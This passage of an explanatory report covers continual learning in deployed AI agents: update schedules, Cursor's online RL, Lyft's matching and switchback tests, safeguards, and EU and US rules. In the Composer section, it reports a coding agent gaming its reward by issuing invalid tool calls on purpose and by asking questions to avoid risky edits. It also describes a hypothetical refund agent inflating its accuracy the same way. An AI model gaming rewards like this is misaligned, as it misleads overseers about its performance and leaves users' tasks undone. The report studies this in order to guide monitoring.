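| Interval between updates | Average loss if a bad update lasts four weeks (points) | Average loss if it lasts a quarter of a week (points) |
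|---|---|---|
| One day | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| One week | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Four weeks | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 13 weeks | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 52 weeks | 13.1 | 13.0 |

A shop that finds bad updates quickly can therefore update more often. If nothing drifts, d is zero and a frozen policy is best. The model assumes that drift is steady, that every update is equally risky and that a fault carries over into later updates until somebody removes it. Small, frequent updates probably do less harm than large ones, which favours continual learning. If the refund rules change suddenly, the shop needs to update the agent the same day, whatever the schedule.

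Late feedback also limits how current a learning agent can be. If the warehouse takes three weeks to inspect a returned kettle, an agent that updates every night is still learning from three-week-old claims.

### The argument for continual learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument has four steps:

1. The world is too complex for the agent to represent the best policy, or to find it with the available time, data and computing power.
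2. The world also keeps changing, through the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals and novel situations.
3. After deployment, the agent still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing, and its developers can trust that reward.
4. No policy that the agent could settle on is then best for every situation it may meet, so the best agent keeps using the reward to adjust.

The fourth step is about the best agent that a learning method could produce. Other learning agents may do worse than a frozen one, because continuing to learn can add random error. Suppose an agent tracks the share of claims that are false by moving its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new result, which is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a genuine one. With α = 0.1, the estimate covers half of any change within seven cases, but if the true share stays at 5%, it is typically wrong by about five percentage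 points. With α = 0.01, the typical error is only 1.5 points, but covering half of a change takes 69 cases.

Many learning methods reduce α towards zero, which makes the estimate more exact but eventually stops it from changing. Behdin and colleagues cite an experiment by Abel and colleagues (2023) in which the environment repeatedly switched and an agent with a fixed α consistently beat one that converged.

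Behdin and colleagues also consider five objections, one of which is that companies already adapt their agents by retraining them. They reply that when people decide on the retraining, human knowledge limits when and how the agent changes. This matters most in fields that people understand poorly, such as exploring other planets, one of their examples. But at the refund desk, human knowledge is an advantage, because managers know the date of a new rule before any claim could reveal it.

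Behdin and colleagues accept that broad training gives an agent a better start, but argue that it doesn't make later learning unnecessary, because it covers only the conditions seen in training. This argument is weaker for agents built on language models, which can follow a new return period as soon as somebody adds it to the prompt. Behdin and colleagues allow that learning from the prompt could count as continual learning. They consider it an open question whether a limited context leaves enough room to explore and to work out which past actions led to which results.

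They answer the objection that some deployments need no further learning by saying that their claim covers only deployments with a usable reward and a world too complex to master. They add that some jobs that look unchanging do change.

The condition about rewards raises a harder problem. A robot vacuum cleaner gets plenty of feedback in a factory full of test instruments but only occasional feedback in a home. Behdin and colleagues suggest that when a reward comes late, the agent may still learn from how promising its intermediate situations were. When rewards are often missing, the agent can learn to predict them, but the researchers acknowledge that existing guarantees for this do not extend to their general setting.

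They limit their conclusion to cases where the rewards are trustworthy, yet they count click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback. These signals can mislead, as the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o probably did.

The remaining objection to continual learning is that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This is a good argument against freezing a policy indefinitely, but it is less convincing against retraining monthly and testing before each release, especially since continual learners can lose plasticity or misevolve.

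Their complaint that companies neglect feedback they already have is easier to accept. Bosch and Olsson (2026), drawing on years of work with software companies, also report in *Learning Loops in the Age of AI* that most of these companies receive ample data from products in use but do not automatically act on it.

### Cursor's code suggestions and coding agent

Cursor Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

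0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor trains it with a policy gradient method, which makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. This method needs on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

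The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted ones. Jain compares the model only with its predecessor, so it is unclear how much a model trained once on the same kind of feedback would have gained.

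Acceptance is also an imperfect target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to measure how much accepted code users kept. Cursor's full reward accounts for the size of a suggestion.

In March 2026, Cursor reported using a similar approach for Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

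In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures.

Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. First, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

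In both cases, the agent found actions that produced no negative feedback. The refund agent could do the same if the shop scored it only on the claims it decided itself. It would then learn to hand every difficult claim to a person, and its measured accuracy would rise.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. They say this depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it failed to do in both cases. They also expect feedback to become less frequent. Users now usually respond within an hour, but an agent that works alone on longer tasks may hear from them only every few hours.

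### Lyft's driver matching

Lyft's system learns the value of having an available driver at a given place and time, meaning the money that driver can expect to earn from then on. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give the basic update after a trip as:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

Here s is the driver's place and time at the start, s′ is the place and time at the destination, r is the fare and d is the length of the trip. γ discounts later earnings, and α sets how far one trip moves the estimate. Suppose an available driver in Oakland has a value of $150. A trip to San Francisco pays $45, and a driver who arrives there has a value of $120 after discounting. The trip is therefore worth $165, or $15 more than expected. With α = 0.1, the value for Oakland rises to $151.50.

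Every few seconds, Lyft uses these values to choose the matches with the highest expected long-term earnings. In Miami on New Year's Eve, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the values climbed above the previous week's, then returned to similar levels by the end of the week. Lyft chose a fairly simple way to calculate them because it considered deep neural networks too opaque for such a critical system.

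To test the algorithm, Lyft could not just assign half of its riders to the new version. Both halves would share the same drivers, so a better distribution of drivers would also help riders matched by the old version. Lyft instead ran a *switchback experiment*, which turns the new algorithm on and off for a whole region:

1. Divide the week into windows and choose at random which version runs in the first window.
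2. Use the other version in the next window, and repeat this for each pair of windows.
3. In the second week, swap the two versions, so that each runs at the same times of the week.
4. Discard data from just before and after each switch, then compare the rest.

Lyft needed windows of more than four hours because most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Shorter windows suffer from *carryover*, in which the effects of one version last into the other's turn. Suppose the new algorithm would eventually add ten rides an hour, and each hour after a switch the number of extra rides moves halfway toward ten or back toward zero. With one-hour windows, the number alternates between 6.7 and 3.3, so the measured gain is only 3.3. With six-hour windows and the first three hours of each discarded, the measured gain is 9.3, but the test has only four windows a day and loses half its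 data.

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) proves that, under its model of carryover, the error of a standard switchback experiment cannot shrink faster than 1/∛T, where T is the number of time periods. Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as many periods. In the paper's simulations, discarding the data collected while the system settles after each switch reduces the error considerably.

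Lyft tested the algorithm in experiments across its markets in 2021. The share of ride requests for which it found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the added revenue at more than $30 million a year. The company then adopted the algorithm everywhere.

Behdin and colleagues present this as evidence for continual learning, but the experiment compared the new system with one that ignored drivers' future earnings. Other ride-hailing systems estimate those earnings from past data and keep the estimates fixed for perhaps a week. Lyft does not report a comparison with a system of that kind, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning in real time.

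### Testing a system that keeps changing

A continual learner keeps changing during a long test. Cursor Tab's cycle allows 12 to 16 versions a day, so a week-long test could cover about a hundred. Such a test can show whether the learning process worked well under that week's conditions, but the next version may still be worse. Testing one saved version instead reveals little about what the agent will learn next.

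An agent that keeps changing also makes other experiments harder to interpret. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), Sébastien Martin, who worked on Lyft's algorithm, gives the example of a team testing new prices. If the matching algorithm changes during the test, the team cannot easily tell which results came from the prices.

### Safeguards before and after release

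Before releasing an update, developers can run a *regression suite*, a fixed set of cases used to check whether the new version has lost abilities the old one had. The suite misses faults in situations it does not contain, and its expected answers can go out of date. It can also miss slow decline. If each nightly update lowers the refund agent's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, a suite of 1,000 cases shows about one extra failure each night, which looks like chance. After 30 nights, accuracy has fallen by three points. Developers would see about 30 extra failures if they also compared each version with the one from a month earlier.

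Test cases taken from recent claims show how well the agent performs under current conditions. Somebody has to supply the right answers first, so the newest cases may not be usable yet. A small sample will also contain few rare claims, and none from customers who stopped using the shop after a wrong refusal.

A limited release then exposes only some customers to the new version. If it handles 5% of the shop's 500 daily claims, it decides 25 a day. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% requires 480 checked cases, which would take 19 days to collect even if staff checked every claim. An agent that updates nightly would have changed 19 times by then. A small release can also miss problems that appear only at scale, such as the surge in Waymo's requests for help. Carmakers have even less room for such trials because, as Bosch and Olsson note, their smaller fleets constrain experiments.

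Running the old and new versions side by side, with customers assigned at random, separates the effect of the update from the effect of other events, such as courier problems in the same period. This comparison can miss effects that spread between the groups. If the new version is too lenient and customers hear about it, both versions will receive more false claims.

A switchback avoids running both versions at once, but it requires the carryover from one version to the next to be short. When carryover is strong, *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) recommends switching versions daily. Longer windows make the experiment longer, and *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) notes that a switchback assumes the market stays much the same throughout. That assumption is least safe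 in environments that drift quickly, which are also where continual learning could help most. Neither design will detect a loss of customer loyalty that takes a year to develop.

If monitoring shows unexpected behaviour, a *fallback policy* can take over, such as an older version of the agent, a simple set of rules or a human team. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping one ready. A fallback helps only if monitoring triggers an alarm, and one that nobody has updated may still apply the 30-day return period. Human teams can also become overloaded, as Waymo's remote assistants did.

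*Rollback* permanently restores an earlier version. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to treat saved models as evolving rather than fixed versions, but a shop that wants to roll back still needs dated copies. Restoring the old policy does not recover refunds already paid or change what customers have learned about getting one. The bad version's decisions also remain in the log and the agent's memory, so the next update can bring the fault back unless developers remove or correct those records.

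### What the law requires

Under Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce the risk of biased feedback loops and address any that occur with suitable measures. A recital of the Act, on the Future of Life Institute's website, also describes monitoring after release as key to dealing with the risks of such systems in time.

The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives two new dates:

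- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers.

According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The amendments leave the wording of Article 15(4) unchanged, but a new provision in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for AI in certain products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

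The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, because the listed fields don't include paying refunds. The rule on feedback loops would also not cover some of the problems described above. A frozen agent can attract false claims without learning anything, and Composer's broken tool calls came from a fault in the reward and were not an obvious case of bias.

In the United States, a maker of medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act then lets the company make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example,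 a company whose software detects strokes might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release an update only if the retrained software still detects at least a set share of strokes.

The AI Act has a similar provision in Article 43(4). Changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment if the provider set them out in advance and the original assessment covered them. Both laws allow a regulator or assessor to approve limits and a procedure for future versions before anyone can test them.
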